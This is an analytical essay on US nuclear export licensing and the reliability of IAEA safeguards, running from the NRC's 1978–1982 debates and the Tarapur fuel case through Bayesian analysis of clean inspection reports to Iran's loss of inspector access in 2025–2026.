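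It was less clear what standard the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should judge by. Lawrence Scheinman, a former official with long safeguards experience, asked at the March hearing what the objective criteria for effectiveness would be. The government did not have a good answer. According to a declassified NRC staff paper, American officials had proposed technical criteria for international safeguards without a formal study to derive them or a rigorous check that they were consistent with one another. The executive branch regarded the criteria as desirable goals that inspectors could not currently meet. An authority that refuses licences because inspections fall short of such a standard is not judging much more rigorously than one that accepts the inspections without examining them.

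The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Hart wanted to suspend exports to countries without nuclear weapons until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could find the safeguards adequate. A House bill, H.R. 6318, would have required a finding that IAEA safeguards on an export would give timely warning of a diversion. The NRC warned that this requirement would in effect stop exports unless the commission could get detailed information from the importing countries, because the IAEA system did not provide it. The requirement would also block sales to countries with good records, where the United States had adequate assurance by other means. Ahearne was simply pleased that Congress was at last addressing the question.

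Under Bradford's rule, the presumption stands unless there are known failings, even if data is lacking. An authority with poor access can therefore apply the rule, but the rule also rewards secrecy, because an inspectorate that reported fewer of its own problems would give the NRC fewer grounds for refusal.

### What refusal would do to the inspectorate

Gilinsky thought that the IAEA's self-appointed protectors would do it a disservice if they closed off discussion of its effectiveness. He believed this would help only governments that wanted to limit the agency's efforts to develop a better system. But refusing a licence goes further than discussing the agency's effectiveness, and most of the witnesses in March 1982 were sceptical of Hart's suspension or opposed it.

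Myron Kratzer, another former official, doubted that other suppliers would follow the American example. If they did not, a customer could buy its fuel elsewhere, subject to the same inspectors and cameras. The United States would lose a sale and some influence without improving the inspections. Kratzer was most concerned that the country would break its international commitments. Hart answered that the United States needed to regain the moral edge, even if a suspension went against its immediate interests.

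Refusals could also reduce what inspectors learn. Kamerer recorded Zablocki's worry that governments might give IAEA inspectors less information if the agency became too open. Scheinman opposed the suspension but favoured more openness, and spoke of "confidence through increased transparency". Neither Zablocki nor Scheinman offered evidence, and the effect probably depends on what becomes public. A government has much more reason to resent a report that its records are unusable than a general statement that reprocessing plants are hard to inspect.

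The IAEA's candour was at greater risk. Gilinsky's case and, indirectly, the NRC's November letter rested on a report in which inspectors criticised their own work. If Washington had started refusing licences because of such reports, customers with seats on the IAEA's Board would have had good reason to press for less critical ones. Gilinsky expected the inspectorate to keep writing critical reports every year, but in January 1978 no exporter had yet lost a sale because of one.

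Bradford's version would have done less damage because the president could still approve a sale under the 1978 Act after the NRC found that the criterion was not met. A reliable ally could get its fuel, and the government would have to admit that it was relying on the ally's record rather than on the inspections. That admission would embarrass the IAEA, but it would describe the decision more accurately than a licence stating that the safeguards criterion had been met.

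## The case for relying on the audit and supplementing it

The rest of the commission shared Bradford's worries about the inspections but did not want to refuse two whole classes of export. In its letter of 18 March 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Zablocki that it placed "considerable reliance" on IAEA safeguards and supplemented them with other means. On this view, an export can go ahead despite a weak inspection because officials may know enough about the customer from other sources, though how well this works depends on those sources and what officials learn from them.

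### A narrow finding and a wide one

The commission divided its judgement between two of the licensing criteria. For the criterion that safeguards "will be applied", it asked only for assurance that a safeguards agreement with the IAEA would cover the export, which is close to the State Department's reading. GAO found in 1981 that the NRC went slightly further in practice, considering the criterion met if the appropriate IAEA arrangements were in effect and it had no significant negative information about their effectiveness.

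The commission considered everything else in its non-inimicality finding, where it assessed the risk that an export would contribute to the spread of weapons. It used "all the information available to us from various sources", including anything it knew about how the IAEA applied safeguards in the importing country. Because the finding covered the customer as well as the inspections, the majority could treat Canada and Pakistan differently, which Bradford's rule did not allow.

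The NRC defended this wider view in July 1982, in its comments on H.R. 6318, the House bill on timely warning. It noted that the existing law on reprocessing also required timely warning, but let officials consider secret intelligence and relations with the customer. The bill would have let them consider only IAEA safeguards, which cannot provide either kind of information. This is a good argument for looking beyond the audit, because an intelligence agency may learn that a government has started to design a bomb, which inspectors would not discover by counting fuel assemblies.

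### Routine and closer review

The commission expected most applications to raise no significant concern, particularly those from countries with long-standing trade or mutual security arrangements with the United States. Its staff would handle these in the standard way. GAO had found that about 85% of licences were for minor exports and that the NRC issued these licences promptly. Reactors, their first loads of fuel and highly enriched uranium for research caused most of the difficulty.

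Exports that did raise significant concerns would get closer review, especially if they were going to sensitive facilities or to plants that were technically hard to safeguard. The commission gave its staff four instructions:

1. Meet senior officials from the executive branch regularly and often, to hear about current issues that might affect licences.
2. Tell the executive branch early in each review that the NRC wants all information bearing on the risk of proliferation.
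3. Check with the agencies again at the end of a worrying case, in case they have learned something new, including from sources that do not routinely report to the NRC.
4. Refer any application that raises a question of inimicality to the commissioners, even if the staff have the authority to approve it.

The third instruction is probably the most useful, because a review can last for months and a recommendation may be out of date by the end. But the instructions did little to improve the NRC's knowledge of the inspections themselves, because they concerned contacts within the American government. The commission acknowledged that its staff were already doing most of what the instructions required. It had also been using the two levels of review for about a year, since well before it warned Congress in November 1981 that inspectors might miss a diversion, so the warning had changed its procedures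 very little.

### What happens when the NRC cannot approve

The NRC still applies much the same criteria. For reactors and their fuel, the eCFR lists several besides those on safeguards, explosives, physical security and harm to the common defense and security. The United States must have an agreement for cooperation with the importing country, and the customer needs American consent before it reprocesses the fuel or passes it to anyone else. A country without nuclear weapons must also have what officials call full-scope safeguards, which are IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including plants unrelated to the American export.

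The president can waive the full-scope requirement in advance by telling the NRC in writing that refusing the export would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. Congress can then review the waiver.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance or denial of licenses*, the State Department first gives the NRC the executive branch's judgement on whether the export would be inimical. The NRC must refuse the licence if the executive branch does not recommend approval. Otherwise, the NRC decides whether the export meets the criteria, based on the assurances it has received and "other information available to the Federal government".

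If the NRC cannot make the findings that the law requires, it must publish its reasons, along with any dissenting views, and send the application to the president. The executive branch can therefore stop an export by itself, but the NRC cannot. President Carter sent fuel to India in 1980 after such a referral.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor that contained American heavy water. But the United States kept supplying fuel for Tarapur, a power station near Bombay, under an agreement that ran from 1963 to 1993. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission split 2–2 over a shipment in 1978, and President Carter authorised it himself, as he told Congress in the White House's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The commission approved another shipment in March 1979 by 3 votes to 2.

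Ahearne was in that majority, and his 30-page opinion relied partly on the conduct of Morarji Desai's government, which he believed had turned away from nuclear weapons. But Desai then left office, and Indira Gandhi, who would not rule out further "peaceful" nuclear explosions, became prime minister.

Two more applications for fuel, totaling 39,718 kg of low-enriched uranium, were waiting, along with five applications for replacement parts. In August 1979 the commission asked the executive branch how the change of leadership affected its advice. The executive branch replied in May 1980. By then, the two years that Congress had given customers to accept full-scope safeguards had run out.

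On 16 May the commission decided unanimously that it could not make the required findings. India had several nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards, and the commission saw no sign that India meant to put them all under inspection. The commission's order appears in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of hearings.

The State Department argued that the requirement did not apply, because the applicant had filed before September 1979 and had reasonably expected to ship the fuel before the deadline of 10 March 1980. The commission replied that Congress had meant the deadline to fall like a "guillotine". On the State Department's reading, an export could escape the requirement even if the executive branch took years to send its advice.

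The commission also doubted India's promises about the fuel. Gilinsky explained in a separate opinion that India had made clear it would consider itself free of its obligations if American deliveries stopped. India could then reprocess the used fuel at Tarapur, which contained more than a tonne of plutonium.

None of these findings depended on how well the IAEA inspected Tarapur. The commission could see from the agreements and India's own statements that the safeguards covered too few plants and that the promises were conditional. Ahearne told the senators that there had been "little debate" this time. The commissioners had split when they had to judge a government's intentions, but they agreed when Congress had given them a definite requirement.

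The commission took no position on whether the president should approve the fuel anyway, though Kennedy said separately that he would support approval. The State Department had already announced that Carter was prepared to approve it if the NRC did not. Brzezinski warned Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the commission's vote would almost certainly make approval by Congress less likely and more politically difficult.

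*Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) authorised the shipments on 19 June. In it, Carter declared that withholding them would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives and would jeopardise national security, as quoted by ThePrint. India had refused full-scope safeguards, but supporters of the export feared that it would treat an American refusal to ship as a breach of the agreement and extract the plutonium. Senator Charles Percy also worried about offending India just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

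Gilinsky had told the U.S. Senate hearing the day before that the argument about plutonium would justify supplying India until 1993, whatever India did. Every shipment, he argued, would add to the used fuel that India could threaten to misuse. If Americans were worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium now, they would be "twice as worried about 200". He also pointed out that Tarapur had enough fuel to run until the beginning of 1983, so refusing these shipments would not have shut it down immediately.

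The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to disapprove the shipments, but on 24 September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them. Both chambers had to disapprove to block the sale, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, so it went ahead.

Carter (1980), in *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India*, welcomed the result in the hope that it would help talks about bringing all of India's nuclear facilities under safeguards. The referral also changed how the government reached its decision. If the NRC had accepted the State Department's reading and India's assurances, it could have issued ordinary licences. Instead, the president had to justify the export under a demanding test, and Congress had to vote on it. But the procedure also made the sale easier to approve than to stop. The NRC could license the fuel only if it found every criterion was met, while opponents in Congress needed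 majorities in both chambers to block it.

### A question that Congress did not answer

The Tarapur decision did not settle how much the quality of inspections should count when a country does have the required safeguards. GAO found that the commissioners disagreed. Some wanted evidence that the IAEA was applying safeguards effectively, while others were satisfied if no available evidence indicated that it was not applying them.

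Congress had contributed to the confusion. Senators debating the 1978 Act generally agreed that the NRC should independently assess whether safeguards were adequate, but they could not agree on how thoroughly or with what evidence. They settled for a clause under which the Act neither required nor prohibited the NRC's own visits to countries and plants.

The commission had tried to learn more. From November 1978 it asked its staff to analyse the available information on safeguards in every country that wanted an American export. It also asked the executive branch to negotiate regular exchanges of information about inspections and national accounting systems in new agreements with customers. NRC officials told GAO that nothing had come of this request. Even so, the commission kept finding that the safeguards criterion was met.

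Against this background, GAO recommended in May 1981 that Congress clarify how much the effectiveness of safeguards should count. Palladino and Ahearne supported the recommendation. In July 1982 the NRC observed that Congress had "never clarified" its intent.

GAO now lists its recommendation as closed and has no information on any action by Congress. The safeguards criterion still contains no standard of adequacy. The majority's approach made this less of a problem, since the NRC could consider the quality of safeguards under the non-inimicality finding. But it also left the commission without a rule for how bad inspections had to be before it should refuse a license.

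### How the NRC reviews exports today

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Management Controls for Material Export Licensing* (2022) gives some idea of how much the additional review involves. The inspector general audits the agency independently of its managers. Under the process the audit describes, the Office of International Programs checks each application and sends it to one office for a safeguards review and to another for a security review. Both offices usually reply within one or two weeks.

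If an application also needs the executive branch's view, that review and the collection of assurances from foreign governments can take from three months to five years. The commissioners, who are the NRC's most senior officials, vote on only a minority of applications, such as those for certain exports to embargoed countries and those that raise significant policy issues.

From 2016 to 2021 the NRC issued 444 licences for exports of nuclear material, an average of 74 a year. The Office of International Programs had the equivalent of five to five and a half full-time staff for this work, and they also handled imports. So few people cannot have given most applications a long independent investigation, although other offices and agencies contributed their own reviews.

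The auditors found nothing ineffective in the NRC's management controls. They compared the licensing process with the federal government's general standards for internal control, and credited the layers of review, the training and the requirement that several managers approve each licence. They suggested sharing a training course with other agencies and updating the written procedures, which some branches lacked. The audit is reassuring evidence that the NRC has a sensible process, but much weaker evidence that reviewers would recognise a dangerous export, because the published results do not include a test of that.

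An earlier audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Source Material Exports to Foreign Countries* (2017), had found more problems. It examined exports of source material, meaning thorium and unenriched uranium. The auditors judged that the NRC's oversight, in coordination with other agencies, was effective overall. But the NRC visited applicants before granting export licences only if they already held another NRC licence to possess the material, and it did not inspect exporters' records afterwards. The auditors wrote that without visits, the NRC could not confirm that some brokers and carriers were legitimate businesses.

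They also found that 32 of 36 applications the NRC approved between 2001 and 2015 did not name a carrier. Those 32 covered nearly 50 million kg of material. The auditors believed the rules required applicants to name one, but licensing staff had read the rules differently. A separate rule required carriers to hold a licence for large shipments of natural uranium, and none of the export staff the auditors asked had heard of it.

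The NRC also compared exporters' reports in a national database with the limits in their licences, and sent the data to the IAEA every month to be matched against other countries' records. A manager explained that the agency had stopped inspecting certain exporters after the 1980s and 1990s because their records were always in order. But in 2009, the year before the NRC dropped its last export inspection procedure, inspectors using that procedure caught a company exporting more than its licence allowed.

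NRC managers disagreed with some of the findings, and source material is far from usable in a bomb, so a light review is defensible. But these companies were in the United States, where the NRC had a legal right to inspect their premises and records. If it did not collect information this easy to get, it is hard to be confident that it would make up for missing information about a reactor abroad.

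### Where the other information comes from

Additional information helps only if it could reveal something the audit missed. Suppose inspectors would miss a particular diversion 30% of the time and American intelligence would miss it 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. But if intelligence analysts stop looking once the inspectors report no diversion, the chance is still 30%, and the second source gives the licensing authority no added protection.

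The NRC told Zablocki that it would continue to rely on the executive branch for information about customers' intentions and capabilities, and for assessments of how the IAEA was applying safeguards. The executive branch had sources on customers' intentions that the inspectors lacked, but it had much less to add about the inspections themselves, which were what had worried the commission in the first place. GAO noted that even the documents setting out the inspection procedures for each plant were confidential and unavailable to the United States.

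Gilinsky's old complaint that foreign policy could hide a judgement about safeguards also applies to the majority's approach. The commission treated long-standing trade and security ties as signs that an export needed only routine review. An ally is less likely to build a bomb secretly, partly because it has more to lose. But refusing an ally is also more embarrassing, and an official who recommends the licence may not know which consideration persuaded him.

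The NRC also could not have ignored politics. Ahearne thought it had no business making foreign policy, yet he changed his mind about India's assurances partly because India's government had changed. He was right to consider this, since a promise about fuel is worth less if the new prime minister may not keep it. It is reasonable to ask officials to distinguish political facts that affect the risk of diversion from diplomatic reasons for accepting that risk. The referral procedure encourages this because the NRC must first explain why it could not make its findings, and the president then decides whether to export anyway. The same rule does not require a similar explanation for the many exports that the NRC approves itself.

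## How much a clean audit conclusion proves

The officials who argued over American nuclear exports between 1978 and 1982 disagreed about how much weight to give a clean report, one in which IAEA inspectors found no diversion. The weight it deserves depends mostly on the detection probability, the chance that inspectors find a violation if there is one. If they would probably have missed a violation, a clean report is almost worthless as evidence that none occurred. Gilinsky complained that nobody in Washington could judge how good the inspections were. Bradford would have refused two classes of export because he thought inspectors were likely to miss a diversion in those cases.

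### Clean reports on 10,000 customers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the detection probability matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing authority thinks a customer has a 5% chance of being in violation of its commitments. Out of 10,000 such customers, 500 would be violators and 9,500 compliant. If inspectors catch 90% of the violators and wrongly flag about 5% of the others, they give clean reports to 50 violators and 9,025 compliant customers. The chance that a customer with a clean report is a violator is then 50 in 9,075, or about 0.55%.

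If inspectors catch only 20% of violators, 400 of them get clean reports. The chance that a clean report belongs to a violator is then 400 in 9,425, or about 4.2%. The authority's estimate before the audit was 5%, so it has learned very little, even though the report could be identical to one from inspectors who catch far more violators.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation before the audit, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean report is

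*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *d* equals *f*, this is just *p*, because an inspectorate that raises the alarm about violators and everyone else at the same rate provides no information.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on how much a clean report proves, but a large effect on how much an alarm proves. With 90% detection, inspectors would flag 450 violators and 475 compliant customers, so fewer than half of the alarms would be genuine. The IAEA explained in its 1983 booklet that it used a 5% false-alarm rate only to decide how many samples to take. The real rate was far lower, because inspectors followed up each anomaly to rule out innocent explanations. If inspectors cleared every compliant customer this way, the chance of a violation after a clean report would fall only from 0.55% to 0.52%.

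### When the remaining chance is low enough

The authority still has to decide whether 0.55% is acceptable. Let *B* be the benefit of the export if the customer complies and *H* the harm if it doesn't. If *q* is the remaining chance of a violation, the expected value of granting the licence is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*. This is positive when *q* is below *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*), so the authority should grant the licence below that threshold and refuse it above.

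Suppose a violation would do 99 times as much harm as a compliant use would do good. The authority should then grant a licence only if the probability of a violation is below 1%. After a clean audit, it should grant the licence if inspectors catch 90% of violators and refuse it if they catch 20%. The break-even detection probability is about 82%, so the authority only needs to know whether the actual probability is above or below that.

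The break-even point also depends on the customer:

| Chance of violation before the audit | After a clean report, 20% detection | After a clean report, 50% detection | After a clean report, 90% detection | Detection needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84% | 0.53% | 0.11% | Almost any |
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.55% | About 82% |
| 20% | 17% | 12% | 2.6% | About 96% |

This supports the NRC majority against Bradford, whose rule would have treated Canada and Pakistan alike. Poor inspections are good enough for a customer that hardly anybody suspects. For a customer with a 20% chance of cheating, even the 90 to 95% detection that the IAEA aimed for would be too low. But the authority has to make its own estimate of the chance of cheating, shown in the left-hand column. An official who wants the sale can always choose 1%, and the audit then has almost no effect on the decision.

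The rule also assumes that a refusal has no consequences of its own. If the customer can buy the same fuel elsewhere, as Kratzer expected in 1982, a refusal prevents less harm, and the authority should accept a higher risk. It should also accept a higher risk if the customer might respond to a refusal by ending inspections of fuel it already has, which was the worry about Tarapur.

A long run of clean reports may prove little more than a single one, because inspectors tend to use the same methods every year. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a continuing violation each year, and each year's chance is independent, a violator has only an 11% chance of escaping detection for ten years. But if the 20% means that inspectors always detect one method of diversion in five and never the other four, the violator's chance of escaping is still 80% after ten years.

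The IAEA wrote in 1983 that nobody had challenged its conclusions and that later inspections had tended to confirm them. For example, inspectors who could not visit a small plant one year went there the next. This is decent evidence that the inspectors were not making mistakes that a later inventory would reveal, but the record would have been the same if there were violations their inspections could never detect.

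### Losing plutonium in the measurements

In 1983, material accounting was the only part of the inspection for which the IAEA could calculate a detection probability. The calculation works well for fuel assemblies, but much less well at a reprocessing plant, where inspectors have to measure liquids and powders. The IAEA put the uncertainty of these measurements at around 1% of the material.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors compare the books with the measurements once a year. If the error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kg, the books and the measurements will differ by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three even when nothing is missing.

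Inspectors must therefore ignore small differences. To keep false alarms to 5%, they can raise the alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But if somebody steals exactly 132 kg, measurement error is as likely to hide part of the theft as to exaggerate it, so inspectors will notice only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the theft must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 264 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities.

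Inspectors would probably miss a smaller theft. They would have about a 26% chance of detecting the loss of 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. If the plant lost one significant quantity (8 kg), they would raise the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. If the chance of a theft that size was 5% before the audit, a clean report from this kind of accounting would lower it to 4.9%.

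In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) made a simpler calculation. He assumed that a reprocessing plant's books and measurements usually differ by 0.5 to 1% of the material processed. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains about 1% plutonium, so for a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of it a year, the difference would be about half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger and process about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Cochran concluded that a state with such a plant could take one significant quantity undetected in about a month.

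His estimate of roughly ten significant quantities a year is how much a state could hide within the normal discrepancy. It is lower than 33 because that figure is how much a state would have to take before inspectors were almost sure to notice. Cochran also thought the IAEA's unit was far too large. He cited an earlier estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a state would need 3 to 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, depending on its technical skill.

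### Cameras and more frequent checks

The IAEA acknowledged these limits in 1983, but thought it would be unreasonable to set inspectors a target that was technically impossible. None of the large plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium was yet under safeguards. With one exception, accounting at the smaller plants it inspected could still detect the loss of one significant quantity, though "sometimes with difficulty".

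At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, the IAEA had set a detection goal of up to five significant quantities. It argued that safeguards could still be effective because a state would have to enrich the stolen uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor, and inspectors might catch it doing so. That argument is reasonable for low-enriched uranium, but it does not work for separated plutonium, which a state can turn into bomb parts without either step.

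The IAEA relied on other measures to make up for the limits of plutonium accounting. Inspectors sealed material that was not in use, took frequent partial inventories, and at some larger plants stayed on site to check material as it moved. A full inventory required shutting down and cleaning out the process, so a plant could do at most four a year, and most operators were reluctant to do more than one or two. The IAEA was therefore studying "near-real-time" accountancy, which uses the plant's own instruments to take many partial inventories while the plant runs.

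More frequent checks would help, though how much depends on the source of the error. If the plant in the example took stock every three months, each balance would cover 2,000 kg with an error of about 20 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 66 kg within a quarter. If the thief spread the loss over the year, and each quarter's error was independent of the others, the loss would have to reach about 132 kg for inspectors to have the same chance of noticing it. But if the error came from a badly calibrated instrument, the readings would be off in the same direction every quarter, and checking more often would not make the annual total more accurate.

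If cameras and seals worked independently of the accounting, they would need to catch about 81% of thefts of one significant quantity to raise the whole system's detection probability to the 82% in the licensing example. They might be that good, but the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate how much they added. It acknowledged that nobody could calculate the overall detection probability at any plant that combined accounting with cameras and seals, which was the normal arrangement. So Gilinsky's complaint that he could not judge the inspections was, to some extent, true of the inspectorate too.

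A state might also take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA thought this unlikely because so many operators and their staff would have to cooperate. It also thought guarding against this would require more intrusive inspections than governments would accept.

Detection can also come too late, as the NRC had warned Congress. Cochran noted that the IAEA aimed to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although it estimated that a state could make bomb parts from the metal in seven to ten days. He considered the estimate realistic because Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even if inspections caught every theft within a month, a detection probability of 100%, a state could finish the parts before anyone noticed.

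### Iraq's undeclared programme

All these calculations concern material inspectors know about. Israel bombed a nuclear research centre in Iraq in June 1981, a few months before American officials told the Senate that inspectors might miss a diversion. Two years later, the IAEA still described Iraq as a long-standing member of the NPT that "was abiding by its safeguards obligations". It added that the planned inspections of the centre's main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect a diversion.

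After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for weapons. For years, the IAEA had checked the material Iraq declared while this programme grew elsewhere. Even an accurate conclusion about the declared material would have been no evidence about undeclared material.

The IAEA anticipated the problem in its 1983 account of deterrence. It wrote that the risk of detection should be high enough to make a state that wanted the bomb choose some route other than secretly diverting declared material. For example, a member of the NPT could withdraw from the treaty, or break it by building nuclear plants hidden from the inspectors. Good inspection of declared material therefore makes undeclared plants relatively more attractive.

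Suppose the 5% chance of a violation in the licensing example consists of a 2% chance that the customer is diverting declared material and a 3% chance that it has a hidden plant. Inspectors catch 90% of diversions but cannot find a hidden plant. After a clean report, the chance of a diversion falls to about 0.2%, while the chance of a hidden plant stays at about 3.1%. The total is about 3.3%, still more than three times the threshold. Even perfect inspections of declared material would reduce it only to about 3.1%.

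Governments responded to such discoveries with the Additional Protocol, which some suppliers now make a condition of export. The protocol gives inspectors some chance of finding a hidden plant, and governments learn from the broader conclusion that inspectors have looked and found no sign of one. But neither has a stated probability of detection.

A small enrichment plant is probably still hard to find. Cochran quoted Marvin Miller's analysis that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would need only about 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power, and would release very little uranium into the air. Miller was much more confident about detecting cheating at plants that inspectors can enter. Since 1995, inspectors had collected and analysed tiny particles from surfaces there, which made it much easier to catch an operator secretly producing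 highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors were less able to tell whether a declared plant was making more low-enriched uranium than its operator reported. A state could send the surplus to a hidden plant, which could then be smaller because part of the enrichment was already done. Weak checks on declared production can therefore also make an undeclared plant harder to find.

The broader conclusion also affects how often inspectors check declared material. The IAEA's usual deadlines for detecting a diversion assume that the state may already have hidden facilities for turning the material into bomb parts. Once the agency has concluded that there are none, it may allow itself more time. This is logical and saves money, but if the broader conclusion is wrong, inspectors may also be slower to notice a diversion of declared material.

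### What the IAEA concludes today

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, breaks down the results:

| Conclusion for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 92 |
| The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
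| Nuclear-weapon states: material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 |
| No conclusion, because the state still has an old small quantities protocol | 15 |

Of the 92 states whose conclusion covered only declared material, 61 had an Additional Protocol in force and were still under IAEA evaluation, and the other 31 had no protocol in force. An exporter to any of the 92 is roughly in the position of the authority with the 2% and 3% risks. This doesn't make these states suspicious, since many have little nuclear activity and a long evaluation doesn't imply wrongdoing.

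The EU reported the same number of broader conclusions for 2025. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the past year and worked at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. About 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards.

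### Iran without inspectors

An inspectorate that loses access can no longer give a clean report, and the licensing authority has to decide how to interpret the missing report. IAEA inspectors stopped work in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. In September, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By 19 November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected, according to the Director General's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025).

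The Board passed a resolution the next day asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities unaffected, but in the period covered by its June 2026 report, inspectors could work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

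The uranium enriched up to 60% is the most worrying material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it before the first attacks, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' operating records. The agency has since lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record linking the material present today to the last verified amount. Even if inspectors turned the cameras back on, they could not see what had happened while the cameras were off.

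Satellite images make up for only a small part of the missing access. The IAEA saw vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and in February 2026 it asked to enter and check the stock. Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal military attack. dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the bombed sites, but that satellites were no substitute for access.

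The agency also does not know exactly where one of the declared plants is. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's November report, in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnels.

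Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency acknowledges that the situation is unprecedented but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. In the same November report, quoted in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency calls the lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern" and encourages Iran to restore access in small steps.

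How much a refusal proves depends on how likely a compliant state would be to refuse in the same position. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 80% of violators and 40% of compliant states would keep inspectors out after being bombed. A refusal would then raise a 5% chance of a violation to about 9.5%. If violators and compliant states were equally likely to refuse, the chance would stay at 5%. Either way, the authority would lack the reassurance that a good inspection would have given it.

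A 5% starting estimate doesn't fit Iran, however. Before the attacks, the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities, and Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have made 60% enriched uranium. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops, so the war can't explain those earlier decisions.

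Ukraine is a useful comparison with Iran because it is also at war. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said inspectors' fieldwork in Ukraine had enabled the IAEA to draw its safeguards conclusion for 2025. Four Western governments noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the agency could draw no conclusion about the declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify.

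Inspectors were back at Bushehr in September and October 2026, and Iran was helping the IAEA bring in equipment to check used fuel before it goes into dry storage. A supplier of fuel for Bushehr could therefore have good evidence that its fuel was still there. On the State Department's 1979 reading of the American safeguards criterion, that fuel would be under safeguards and the criterion would be met, even though the inspectors did not know where the 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was.

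## Licensing when a deficiency is known

A government that licenses fuel for Bushehr would know what is wrong with the inspections in Iran, because the IAEA has reported it. Bradford and the NRC majority disagreed in 1982 about whether to grant licenses in such cases, and supplier governments have since faced similar choices over India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. They have mostly gone ahead, though they differed in what they asked for beforehand and in how openly they admitted the problem.

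### Five tests

An acknowledged deficiency may justify refusing a licence, approving some exports but not others, or only attaching conditions. The right response depends on five things:

1. Relevance: does the weakness touch the question that the licence turns on?
2. Confinement: does it affect only certain items or sites?
3. Other evidence: could another source reveal what the audit would miss?
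4. Repair: has somebody promised to correct it by a date?
5. Identification: does the authority know which applicants it affects?

If a weakness is irrelevant to the decision, the authority can ignore it. Poor measurement of plutonium at reprocessing plants is no reason to refuse fuel to a country that has no such plant and will not send its used fuel to one. If the weakness is relevant but confined, the authority can limit its reliance on the audit, for example by licensing reactor fuel and refusing reprocessing equipment. But it can do this only if it knows which customers have the problem. Gilinsky could not do this in 1978 because the IAEA would not name the countries with unusable records.

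A customer's promise to fix a deficiency is usually a poor substitute for other evidence, because exports are hard to take back. Fuel delivered in the first year will still be in the country if the customer breaks its promise in the fifth. The promise is worth much more if the supplier holds back the goods until the customer has fixed the deficiency.

If the weakness is relevant and none of the other tests helps, the authority can no longer rely on the audit. It may still grant the licence because it trusts the customer or wants something in return.

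### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an association of 48 states that sell nuclear technology and agree on common export guidelines that are not legally binding. Since 1992 the guidelines had called for members to supply reactors and fuel only to countries with full-scope safeguards or to the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the treaty, and would not open its military plants to inspectors. The NRC had declined to license fuel for Tarapur in 1980 because India did not accept full-scope safeguards.

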